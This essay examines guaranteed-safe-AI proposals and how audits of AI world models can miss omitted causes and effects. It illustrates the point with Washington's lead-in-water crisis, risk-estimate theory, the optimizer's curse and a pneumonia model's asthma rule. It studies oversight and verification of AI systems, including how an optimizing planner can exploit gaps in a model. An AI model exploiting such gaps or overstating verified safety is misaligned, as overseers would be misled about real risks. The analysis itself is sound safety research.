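# What model inspection misses: omitted variables and missing mechanisms in audits of AI world models

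## What it means for a checked model to leave something out

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee about their effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They criticise current testing because it can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

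The design has three parts. The *world model* is an explicit mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's variables. The *verifier* proves that an output meets the safety specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. A valid proof therefore establishes that an output is acceptable if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the AI system itself may stay uninterpretable, so people have to trust the world model instead of the system.

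Someone therefore has to inspect the world model before anyone relies on proofs about it. This inspection, by people or tools, is a *model audit*. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 has no world model. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature. Level 3 uses causal models "fully audited by human domain experts". Level 4 uses formally verified abstractions of physical law. Level 5 has no world model and instead requires safety in every possible world. They doubt that engineers can write an accurate enough model by hand for systems that deal with human users, economies or ecosystems. They suggest that language models could write it, in which case the auditors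 would be reading a model that no person had written.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are "relevant to the safety specification". They also write that it need not be a "complete" model of the world, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting. These statements are consistent if modellers leave out only what is irrelevant to the specification, but somebody has to know what is relevant. Auditors at Level 3 can inspect the model, but they have no list of the things its writers never thought of.

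### Lead in Washington's water

A case from public health illustrates the problem. It involved no AI system, but a regulated decision was made for a sound technical reason, and harm occurred through a different mechanism.

*District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, explains that three bodies share responsibility for drinking water in Washington, D.C. The Washington Aqueduct, which the Army Corps of Engineers runs, treats the water. The District's Water and Sewer Authority (WASA) delivers it and tests it at household taps. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees both.

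On 1 November 2000 the Aqueduct began using chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, instead of free chlorine to keep water disinfected in the pipes. Free chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products such as trihalomethanes, which regulators suspected of causing cancer and possibly miscarriage. Chloramine forms fewer of them. EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine* (2004) reports that by-products fell by an estimated average of 47% after the change.

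The harm came from lead service connections, the pipes that join a building to the water main. WASA estimated in 2003 that 23,071 of its roughly 120,000 connections were lead. According to EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007), the Aqueduct had raised its chlorine dose in the mid-1990s to control bacteria, and the strongly oxidising water probably turned the mineral scale on the pipe walls into lead dioxide, a form of tetravalent lead, or Pb(IV), that hardly dissolves. Chloramine oxidises less strongly, so after the switch to it the scale probably shifted towards divalent compounds, Pb(II), which dissolve much more readily when the water's pH is low. Washington's pH varied between about 7.0 and 8.9. EPA attributes the problem to this combination of conditions, not to any single event, and adds that other cities with lead plumbing would not necessarily get the same result from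 the same change of disinfectant.

Federal rules set an "action level" for lead of 15 micrograms per litre (15 parts per billion). A utility exceeds it when more than a tenth of its tap samples are above that level, so the relevant figure is the 90th percentile. EPA tabulates WASA's results as follows.

| Monitoring period | Samples | 90th percentile (µg/L) | Share above 15 µg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
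| July–December 1998 | 108 | 7 | 4% |
| July–September 1999 | 55 | 12 | 5% |
| July 2000–June 2001, as first reported | 50 | 8 | 8% |
| July 2000–June 2001, recalculated | 52 | 36 | 17% |
| July 2001–June 2002 | 53 | 75 | 49% |
| January–June 2003 | 104 | 40 | 26% |
| July–December 2003 | 108 | 63 | 32% |
| January–June 2004 | 108 | 59 | 68% |
| July–December 2004 | 130 | 59 | 31% |

The two rows for 2000–2001 explain part of the delay. Because earlier results had been good, EPA had cut the required testing in February 2000 to 50 sites once a year. WASA then left some results out of its first calculation after the switch and reported 8 instead of the 36 given by the full set. It did not tell EPA of an exceedance until August 2002. After a 2004 investigation, EPA concluded that the utility had detected high lead in early 2001, according to *Investigation Proves WASA Broke Lead Law* (Water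 & Wastes Digest, 2004), which relays a Washington Post story. The public learned of the problem in January 2004, when local media reported that tests the previous summer had found elevated lead in more than 4,000 homes. The 2009 article *Out of Plumb* reports readings above 300 parts per billion in hundreds of homes and above 5,000 in a few homes and one school.

Evidence linking the lead to the disinfectant came even later. Every spring the Aqueduct switched back to free chlorine for some weeks. In April 2004 WASA used the switch to test seven homes with lead service lines, taking 20 to 30 one-litre samples at each before and during the change. At the two sites EPA highlights, lead fell by up to a factor of ten. EPA warned against drawing firm conclusions from so little data, and it did not order a return to chlorine, which would have brought the by-products back. In August the Aqueduct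 began adding orthophosphate, which forms a protective coating in the pipes, and the District met the lead standard from the first half of 2005.

Lead in the District's water was a known problem by October 2000, since the District had exceeded the action level in several rounds of testing between 1992 and 1994. In 1998 consultants compared ways of controlling pH and even recommended a dose of phosphoric acid in case the Aqueduct decided to use an inhibitor. EPA settled on pH adjustment in February 2000. But the conventional chemistry behind the federal lead rule assumed that Pb(II) compounds line the pipes and that pH and alkalinity control how much lead dissolves. Schock and colleagues gave a conference paper on Pb(IV) scale in 2001, after the switch, and its title calls tetravalent lead a "hitherto unrecognized" control on lead in tap water. Thomas Jacobus, the Aqueduct's general manager,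 told The Washington Times (2004) that if chloramine was the cause, "we didn't know it at the time". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his statement does not prove that nobody had warned him, but it is consistent with the chemistry published at the time.

### Misstatements, omissions, causes and effects

Suppose an AI system had proposed the change to chloramine in 2000, and planners had certified the change using the guaranteed safe AI approach. Their world model takes the choice of disinfectant, *u*, and computes two quantities at the tap: the level of pathogens, *p*, and the level of by-products, *b*. The safety specification sets a limit on each, and the limit for *b* is the federal one of 80 parts per billion for trihalomethanes. The verifier proves that both levels stay below their limits with chloramine. Experts audit the equations and find them correct.

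The audit could have gone wrong in several ways, some easier to see than others. A *misstatement* is a false claim in the model, such as a wrong rate or a wrong causal direction. If the model had chloramine producing more trihalomethanes than chlorine does, an auditor could check that claim against laboratory data and remove it. A *declared omission* is something that the modellers left out and listed as left out. If a note read "corrosion of pipes not modelled", the auditor could ask who else was handling corrosion, or refuse to sign until somebody was. An *undeclared omission* is something missing from the model that no document mentions. Here the auditor reads true equations about bacteria and by-products, and nothing in them prompts her to consider the pipes.

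An omission is undeclared until someone writes it down where the auditors will see it, even though a corrosion chemist in the same building may know all about the missing mechanism. Some undeclared omissions are therefore failures of communication, and bringing in more reviewers might fix them. Others, like the omission of Pb(IV)'s role in 2000, were, judging by the record, near the limit of what anyone knew at the time.

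Omissions also differ in what is missing. Lead appears nowhere in the imagined certificate. Lead contamination is an *omitted effect*, a consequence for a quantity the model does not contain. Since the specification uses only the model's variables, it cannot limit lead either, and the proof stays valid however much lead comes out of the tap.

Planners with more foresight might add lead, *ℓ*, to the model, require that it not exceed 15, and compute it in the conventional way, as a function of pH and alkalinity: *ℓ* = *h*(pH, alkalinity). In the real pipes, lead also depended on the oxidising strength of the water, which the disinfectant helps to set. Oxidising strength is an *omitted cause*: a missing variable or mechanism that influences a quantity the model does contain. In this second model, changing the disinfectant at constant pH doesn't change the predicted lead, so the verifier will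 certify the change even though the model includes lead.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover only the effects relevant to the specification, so it matters whether the model omits a cause or an effect. If the specification mentions lead, a model that omits a cause of lead violates the requirement. But a literal reader can argue that a model may omit lead as an effect when the specification doesn't mention it. A broader specification, such as the paper's example that the AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human, would close that gap. Yet someone must still translate "harm" into the model's variables, and a planner who has not thought of lead will define harm as infection and cancer.

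The line between misstatement and omission is less firm than the definitions suggest. If the planners had written "the scale in these pipes is Pb(II)", their omission would have become a false statement that inspectors could check. An expert in 2000 might well have approved it, because it was the textbook view. But a written claim can prompt someone to cut out a length of pipe and look. Researchers had done so by 2004, and found Pb(IV) on the inside of the District's pipes. Modellers who write down their background assumptions turn some omissions into claims that others can test, though they cannot do this for assumptions they don't know they are making.

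### Judging the decision instead of the model

The alternative to auditing a model is to look at what the AI system proposes to do or has done. *Decision review before effects* means judging a concrete AI output before its consequences are known, and *decision review after effects* means judging it by its observed consequences. People who argue for "judging concrete decisions" often conflate the two, and the Washington case shows how much the difference matters.

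Unlike the model's auditors, a panel considering the proposal "replace chlorine with chloramine" in October 2000 would have been free to trace the water from the plant to the tap and ask what it touches on the way. A concrete proposal may remind people of things that equations do not. But the panel would have had only its members' knowledge, with no lead readings from chloraminated water in those pipes, and Jacobus's remark suggests that the people in charge did not make the connection. Dalrymple and colleagues rate unaided judgement low, placing a pool of human judges who rely on intuition and preference at Level 1 on their 0-to-7 scale of safety specifications.

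The strength of reviewing a change after its effects appear is that they can be measured even if no one has thought of the mechanism. After the switch, WASA's tap samples detected the lead, although they were collected for routine compliance and not designed to test chloramine. But detection depended on arrangements that nearly failed. Federal rules happened to require lead testing at household taps, and even so, a thinned-out sample and a faulty calculation hid the first bad year. More than three years passed before the spring experiment tied the switch to the lead, and people drank the water throughout that time.

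### The argument under test

The case against model audits can now take a form precise enough to check. It has four premises.

1. Inspection covers only what is written in the model.
2. Undeclared omissions are common, and they matter to safety.
3. Auditors do not lower their confidence enough to allow for them.
4. Concrete decisions reveal what the model lacks.

The conclusion is that audits of models are more overconfident than judgments of decisions are. Auditors are *overconfident* when the systems they call safe turn out to be safe less often than their stated probability. If auditors declare a hundred systems safe with 99% confidence each, and ten turn out unsafe, they were overconfident. A single unsafe system would not show this, because even well-calibrated claims made with 99% confidence are wrong about once in a hundred times.

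The premises need different kinds of evidence. The premise that inspection covers only what is written is nearly true by definition if inspection means reading, but auditors can also use checklists and data from outside the model, and then the premise depends on how well those work. Finding out whether undeclared omissions are common requires counting them across many models. Washington is only one case, and somebody picked it because it went wrong. The claim about auditors' confidence needs evidence about their psychology and professional habits. An auditor who knows that models leave things out could certify a model with 90% confidence instead of 99% and be perfectly calibrated without finding any omissions.

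The main problem is the claim that concrete decisions reveal what the model lacks. The Washington example supports this claim for review after a decision takes effect, but by then the harm has happened. Only review beforehand can stop an irreversible action. For that kind of review, the claim means that people notice more when they look at a proposal than when they look at a model, and the lead case doesn't support it. Even if reviewers of decisions uncover more than auditors of models, they might overstate their confidence just as much. The comparison in the conclusion therefore needs evidence about how sure both groups are, as well as about what they find.

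Critics of guaranteed safe AI have argued mainly for the first two premises. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that given a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer must still convince others that the model matches reality closely enough, and reality is complicated and "partially unknown". He gives the example of a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that each sequence they produce is safe for humans. He thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

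Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification in a mixed portfolio and objects to over-claiming. He would replace the world model with direct threat modelling, in which people list what worries them and ask why each worry would or would not come true. That may well be a better use of the same hours, though the talk offers no comparison. But threat modelling has the same problem with omissions, since a team listing the threats from chloramine in 2000 could have left out lead as easily as the modellers did.

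Other critics argue that proofs hold only for symbols and rules. Engineers who verify a spacecraft's landing software can show that the code is free of certain faults, but not that the craft will land. These critics add that the dangers people most fear from AI involve human bodies and minds, which no one can model in the necessary detail, and that even a modeller with a perfect set of laws would need accurate measurements of the world's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this last point in a footnote, where they say that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Similarly, a modeller could not have deduced from general chemistry which form of lead was in the scale in Washington's pipes, because the scale was the residue of years of chlorine dosing.

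Much of this second line of criticism concerns accuracy and feasibility, and a modeller could answer part of it by declaring what the model does not cover. Such a declaration is less help with Hatfield-Dodds's remark about the unknown part of reality, since nobody can declare an omission they haven't noticed. Proponents reply to both, arguing for example that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world and that modellers can build in an allowance for what they leave out.

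## Theory: what a safety proof is worth if the model may be incomplete

A safety proof limits the chance of harm only on condition that the world model is good enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this condition does to very small risk estimates. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers have really learned the probability of catastrophe *given that the report's argument is sound*, and the argument may have a flaw that its authors missed. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the laws of probability give

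P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

The same sum applies to a verified AI system. Let *p* be the probability that the world model is adequate, δ the limit on harm that the verifier proves, and *h* the chance of harm if the model is inadequate. Then

P(harm) ≤ *p*δ + (1 − *p*)*h*.

With the invented figures δ = 10⁻⁶, *p* = 0.99 and *h* = 0.01, the first term is about 10⁻⁶ and the second is 10⁻⁴, so the total is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the proved limit. Strengthening the proof to δ = 10⁻⁹ lowers the total by only 1%, whereas raising *p* to 0.999 lowers it by almost 90%.

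Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system at the required precision. Newtonian mechanics is false but adequate for many purposes. For the sum above to limit *harm*, the relevant features must include everything people would count as harm, whether or not the safety specification mentions it. A model of Washington's water that omits lead would be inadequate even if its other equations were good, and a proof based on it would limit only breaches of the specification.

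Two of their historical cases involve omitted causes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected lithium-7's contribution to the explosion. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers knew the underlying physics and could have included it. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from its loss of heat, but he could not have included the heat produced by radioactive decay because nobody yet knew about it.

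If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be lower, but almost any other value is higher. With a moderate estimate, the correction could go either way. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, but no one can be that sure of having made no mistake.

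### Where the error rate comes from

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include uncertainty about itself, with a simple example in a footnote. Suppose the specification covers *n* time steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that the verifier has proved safe in the model will then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

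The proof holds if the model is right at every step. If ε is the chance of an error at a step when there has been none before it, the chance of getting through all *n* steps without an error is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is cautious because it treats every error in the model as a violation, which amounts to setting *h* = 1. With ε = 10⁻⁴, it guarantees about a 90% chance of avoiding a violation over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. Guaranteeing 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 10⁻⁵.

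The formula is correct, but the verifier can't supply ε, because it works only within the model. If modellers add ε as a parameter, the claim that they have set it high enough becomes one more premise that could be false. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can allow for an error in one of its parts, but no argument can fully allow for its own failure. Allowing for that failure takes a second argument from outside the first. A probability distribution over many world models, which Dalrymple and colleagues also propose, has the same limit. The probabilities of the candidate models add up to one, so none is left for a model outside that set unless someone reserves a share for it.

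One outside source is the model's own record of predictions, which works as long as conditions stay the same. Washington's lead results for 1998 and 1999 met the federal standard and would have supported a small ε for the conventional lead chemistry, but they came before the Aqueduct changed the disinfectant.

A missing mechanism may also be dormant for years and then act every day, so the errors it causes are not independent from step to step. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 1% chance that such a mechanism exists. The model then stays right with probability at least 99%, whether the system runs for ten steps or 10,000. If she puts ε = 0.01 into the formula for 1,000 steps, she gets a guarantee of 0.004%, which is valid but too low to be useful. If she uses the tiny error rate from the years when the mechanism was dormant, the guarantee is high but may be false.

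The other source is the record of similar arguments. Ord and colleagues cite a raw retraction rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for biomedical papers, and an estimate that the rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They regard such rates as a lower limit on serious error, because a flaw that nobody notices doesn't lead to a retraction.

They also examine a 1999 paper that formed a key part of the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven. It used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk of making a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but overlooked that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. The collider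 had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this omission. They corrected for it and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so the danger turned out to be no greater than the paper had claimed. In the terms of the sum above, 1 − *p* was larger than the safety report implied, but *h* may have been very small.

### What a clean audit should do to an auditor's confidence

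An auditor who accepts all this can state a lower probability. Whether she is overconfident depends on how well she knows what her audits miss. For example, suppose 30% of models contain a misstatement and 30% contain an undeclared omission, independently of each other. Suppose also that an audit catches 80% of the misstatements and 10% of the omissions, and never raises a false alarm.

| | Misstatement | Undeclared omission |
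|---|---|---|
| Models with the fault before the audit | 30% | 30% |
| Faults that the audit catches | 80% | 10% |
| Models with the fault after a clean audit | 8% | 28% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. Out of 100 models, 70 have no misstatement and 6 have one that the audit misses, so 70 of the 76 models that pass, or 92%, have no misstatement. For omissions, the audit misses 27, so the figure is 70 out of 97, or 72%. The probability that a model is free of both faults rises from 0.49 before the audit to 0.92 × 0.72, or about 0.66, if it passes the whole audit.

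An auditor who believes that she catches 80% of both kinds of flaw will put the chance that a model she passes is sound at 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, when it is actually about 66%. A colleague who misses as many omissions but knows it will say 66% and be calibrated. Even an auditor who never noticed an omission could be calibrated by saying 64%. Missing omissions doesn't by itself make auditors overconfident, so the case against model audits needs its third premise, that auditors fail to allow for what they miss. The arithmetic can't show whether they do, and only experiments on reviewers can supply real detection rates.

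The independence assumption may slightly understate the audit's value, because the quality of what a model includes can reveal a little about what it omits. Suppose half of all modelling teams are careful, with a 10% chance of each fault, and half are careless, with a 50% chance. The average chance of each fault is still 30%, but a clean audit suggests that the team was careful, so the chance of a remaining omission falls to 24%, instead of 28% under independence.

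If we assume that any fault makes a model inadequate, we can use these probabilities in the harm sum. With *h* = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the calibrated auditor gets a risk of about 0.34%. The overconfident auditor gets about 0.15%, which understates the risk by a factor of about two. Someone who forgets that the proof is conditional and quotes its limit as the risk understates it by a factor of more than 3,000.

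### The qualification problem

Modellers can't avoid the problem by listing everything that could matter, because they can't finish the list. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription* (1980) and illustrated it with crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other. A programmer can keep adding conditions until the rule is too long to be useful, and people will still think of more.

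He illustrates it in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the same paper, with a puzzle about getting both groups across a river in a small boat. A listener proposes using a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. After hearing the intended solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. Rewording the puzzle can exclude each of these, but the listener will think of another.

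People cross rivers anyway, because they assume that nothing will go wrong except what the known facts imply. Circumscription, McCarthy's formal version of this assumption, lets a program conclude that the only things that can stop the boat are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. The conclusion is correct only if those facts include all the relevant ones. McCarthy accepts this step as an inference in puzzles, where convention rules out sea monsters, but for real situations he calls it "a rule of conjecture".

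A world model contains the same conjecture, but it is easy to overlook. When planners compute lead from pH and alkalinity, they assume that nothing else that might change will affect lead. The verifier treats the equation as a premise. McCarthy describes the monotonicity of ordinary proof, meaning that whatever follows from a set of sentences still follows when one adds more. So if a chemist adds "the scale in the pipes is Pb(IV)", the proof is still formally valid, and she has to say that the equation itself is wrong to invalidate the certificate.

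McCarthy doubts that probabilities would solve this problem, because people usually settle on the normal interpretation before they think of sea monsters, so they never set up a space of possibilities in which a sea monster could have a probability. This describes an undeclared omission well. But an insurer can use the record of past crossings to estimate the risk that "something else goes wrong" without naming any monster, and the term (1 − *p*)*h* likewise covers unnamed failures. The estimate is enough to set a premium, but it doesn't identify what the crew should look for.

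The qualification problem implies that every model of an open-ended world leaves things out, but the omissions don't necessarily matter. Most rowboats, for example, do get across. The problem concerns the conditions an action needs to work, so it is mainly about omitted causes. Omitted effects correspond to what AI researchers call the ramification problem, the difficulty of listing an action's indirect consequences.

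### Planning against an incomplete model

Setting *h* = 0.01 meant assuming that an inadequate model is usually harmless. That may be reasonable for plans that resemble what people have done before, but 0.01 could be much too low if an AI system searches for the best plan according to the model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result of this kind about objectives. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so she can't have unlimited amounts of all of them, and each attribute has a minimum value. She gives a robot an objective that includes fewer than *L* of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

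Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the process would not have converged.

An attribute can reach its floor without disaster, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which disaster follows. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Some unmentioned attribute must also have a floor so low that the situation becomes bad before the attribute reaches it. Under these conditions, for any level of welfare, a low enough floor guarantees that the robot eventually reduces the person's welfare to that level or below. In one example, the designer of a recommender system values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity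 of content and the community's well-being, but the system optimises only the first two. Total value rises at first, then falls below its starting point.

The result carries over fairly directly to omitted effects. If neither the AI system's objective nor its safety specification mentions lead, the system will allow more lead exposure wherever that improves something they do mention. Washington had such a trade-off, since the switch that cut by-products probably let lead levels rise.

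The theorem has two limits here. First, it concerns a quantity that the robot maximises, whereas a safety specification is a condition to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to avoid the pressure to maximise. That helps if the system then stops, but not if it goes on to maximise profit or speed among the plans that pass. Second, and more importantly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave attributes out of the *objective*, while their robot acts in the real world under its real constraints. They prove nothing about a planner whose model includes an attribute but has the wrong mechanism for it.

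*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) comes closer to that case. An analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the alternative she picks will, on average, be worth less than she estimated.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the chosen alternative with the truly best one. The chosen alternative has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The estimate for the best alternative is right on average, so the overestimate for the chosen one is zero or more on average.

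A planner that searches more widely should expect more disappointment. If the alternatives are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates for three alternatives, 1.54 for ten, and about 3.2 for a thousand. Real differences between the alternatives reduce it. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment for three alternatives is 0.54, according to a correction Smith and Winkler published in 2007. Their original paper gave 0.22.

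A missing mechanism causes this sort of error if it affects some plans and not others. In the conventional lead model, the prediction could be about right for chlorine and far too low for chloramine, so a planner comparing the two would favour chloramine. If the mechanism affects every plan equally, the errors are similar across plans and choosing among them adds little or no further disappointment, although the model may still be badly wrong about all of them. The theorem also assumes estimates that are right on average, but a model that omits a hazard is too optimistic even before anyone chooses a plan.

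Neither theorem gives the size of the increase in *h*, which depends on whether the missing mechanism affects the plans that the planner tends to choose. Suppose the mechanism makes 1% of the certified plans harmful. If the planner picks among them at random, *h* is 0.01, as in the worked example. But if the planner picks the cheapest plan, and the harmful plans are cheaper because they skip a precaution whose purpose is missing from the model, then *h* is close to 1. With *p* = 0.99, this raises the total risk from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻².

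Orthophosphate, which brought Washington's lead down, would have been such a precaution. In a model where only pH and alkalinity affect lead, adding it costs money without lowering lead, so a planner minimising cost would never add it. If cost were unrelated to the missing mechanism, *h* would stay at 1% however hard the planner searched.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates with scepticism and pull them towards a prior expectation. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for that would come from, which is the same difficulty as with ε. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider letting a person watch the world and revise the objective as the robot works. This can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. The person reviews decisions after seeing their effects, and the model assumes they see every attribute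 at every step, whereas nobody in Washington could see the lead without testing for it.

### The reply that every method rests on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Besides allowing for model uncertainty, they reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if the system can predict the world that well, a good enough world model must be possible. They also call the objection "fully general", because every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and they argue that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

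Both replies weaken the claim that safety proofs are *impossible*. But the reply about capable systems shows only that some system can predict accurately, and that system may be a neural network that nobody can read. An auditor needs the prediction in a form she can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that for human behaviour there may be a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If the AI system has learned a mechanism that the audited model lacks, the system's competence is no reason to trust the proof.

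Testing and modelling both rest on assumptions, but model audits may still be overconfident by comparison, because the two methods can differ greatly in how often their assumptions fail, how much harm follows, and how much confidence their users express. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, which supports a low failure rate until other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around it. This test can fail when conditions change, but because it takes place on real roads, it can pick up the effects of mechanisms nobody has written down. Tap samples from real pipes likewise picked up lead before anyone had explained it. A tester still has to choose what to measure, and one who measured only by-products would have missed the lead, as the modellers did. Testing's advantage over modelling is therefore much smaller for omitted effects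 than for omitted causes.

Explicit assumptions are easier to check, but the assumption that nothing outside the model matters is usually left unstated. Auditors may be less likely to ask about it when a certificate gives a figure like 10⁻⁶, though this would have to be tested by studying auditors rather than proved mathematically.

Even if safety proofs are overconfident, that may not be a reason to prefer reviewers' judgment. Suppose a certificate puts the risk at 10⁻⁶ when the true risk is 10⁻⁴, while a panel of reviewers says 5% and harm follows 5% of the time. The panel is calibrated, but its decisions are 500 times as dangerous. Overconfidence matters because people act on the stated figure, for instance by running the system more often or removing other safeguards.

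Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument reduces the total risk if it can hold when the first one fails. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used several such arguments about black holes. It argued that they would decay at once. It added that if they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous, and that if they could lose it, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. In the worked example, a separate check that prevents nine tenths of the harm from inadequate models would cut the risk from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻⁵. This holds only if the check doesn't share the model's omissions, and a panel drawn from the chemists who wrote the model probably would share them.

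## Theory: which omissions leave a trace in the data

The worked example of an audit assumed that auditors catch 10% of undeclared omissions, but the real rate must depend on the kind of omission. When someone fits a model to data and leaves out a cause, the remaining numbers shift to make up for it, and a reader may notice the shift. Leaving out an effect need not change anything else in the model.

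### How a missing cause changes a coefficient

Suppose that an outcome *y* depends on *x* and *z*, and that *z* tends to vary with *x*:

*y* = β*x* + γ*z* + *e*

*z* = δ*x* + *u*

Here *e* and *u* are random errors unrelated to *x*. A modeller who has never thought of *z* regresses *y* on *x* alone, which means finding the straight line that best predicts *y* from *x*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

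*y* = (β + γδ)*x* + (γ*u* + *e*).

The last bracket is unrelated to *x*, so the regression estimates β + γδ instead of β. The difference, γδ, is the *omitted-variable bias*. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) describe this bias in *Making sense of sensitivity* as the missing variable's "impact times its imbalance". The impact γ is how much *y* changes with *z*, and the imbalance δ is how much *z* differs between cases with different *x*. If either is zero, there is no bias.

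The bias can reverse the sign of an effect. For example, a hospital might want to predict deaths from pneumonia, with *x* = 1 for patients with asthma and *z* = 1 for patients who receive intensive care. The figures are invented.

| | Risk of death without intensive care | Risk with intensive care | Share who receive it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 12% | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| Asthma | 17% | 7% | 90% | 8% |

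Asthma raises the risk by five percentage points whatever care a patient gets, so β = 5. Intensive care lowers it by ten points (γ = −10), and asthmatics are 80 points more likely to receive it (δ = 0.8). A regression on asthma alone therefore gives 5 − 8 = −3, and the fitted equation is

risk = 11% − 3% × asthma.

Nothing in this equation shows that it omits intensive care. Data on more patients would make the estimate of −3 more precise but would not reveal the omission. Someone could safely use the equation to forecast deaths under present care, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatics home would raise their risk of death from 8% to 17%.

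Intensive care is a consequence of asthma in this example. Statisticians worry more often about a *confounder*, a missing variable that influences both *x* and *y*, but the same formula applies.

### The asthma rule

Researchers met this problem in a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). They trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

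But a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needed a medical background to question it. The team asked the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The team could have corrected the asthma problem in the neural networks, but decided against using them on patients because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but stored it in a weight that anyone could read and change.

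This case is the best evidence that inspection can reveal what is missing from a model. None of the 46 patient features in the dataset recorded the treatment patients later received, yet people discovered the gap by reading one line of the model.

It worked because the missing variable had reversed the sign of an effect whose true direction everybody knew. Suppose asthmatics in the invented hospital were only 30 points more likely to get intensive care. The coefficient would be 5 − 3 = +2, less than half the true figure, but an auditor would probably accept it. In newer subjects, the true direction may also not be common knowledge. Few people in 2000 could have said whether changing the disinfectant would raise or lower the lead in Washington's water.

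The original pneumonia project missed two patterns in its data even though it had readable models. Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the patients with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, the two patterns missed earlier. They suspected the same explanation, early and aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. Slides from Caruana (2022), *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, also list heart disease and an obstructed airway.

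Larger models are harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, but examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients. They also warn that a strange curve can have several causes. For instance, the jump in predicted pneumonia risk at about age 67 might reflect retirement, an unmeasured variable or overfitting to chance patterns.

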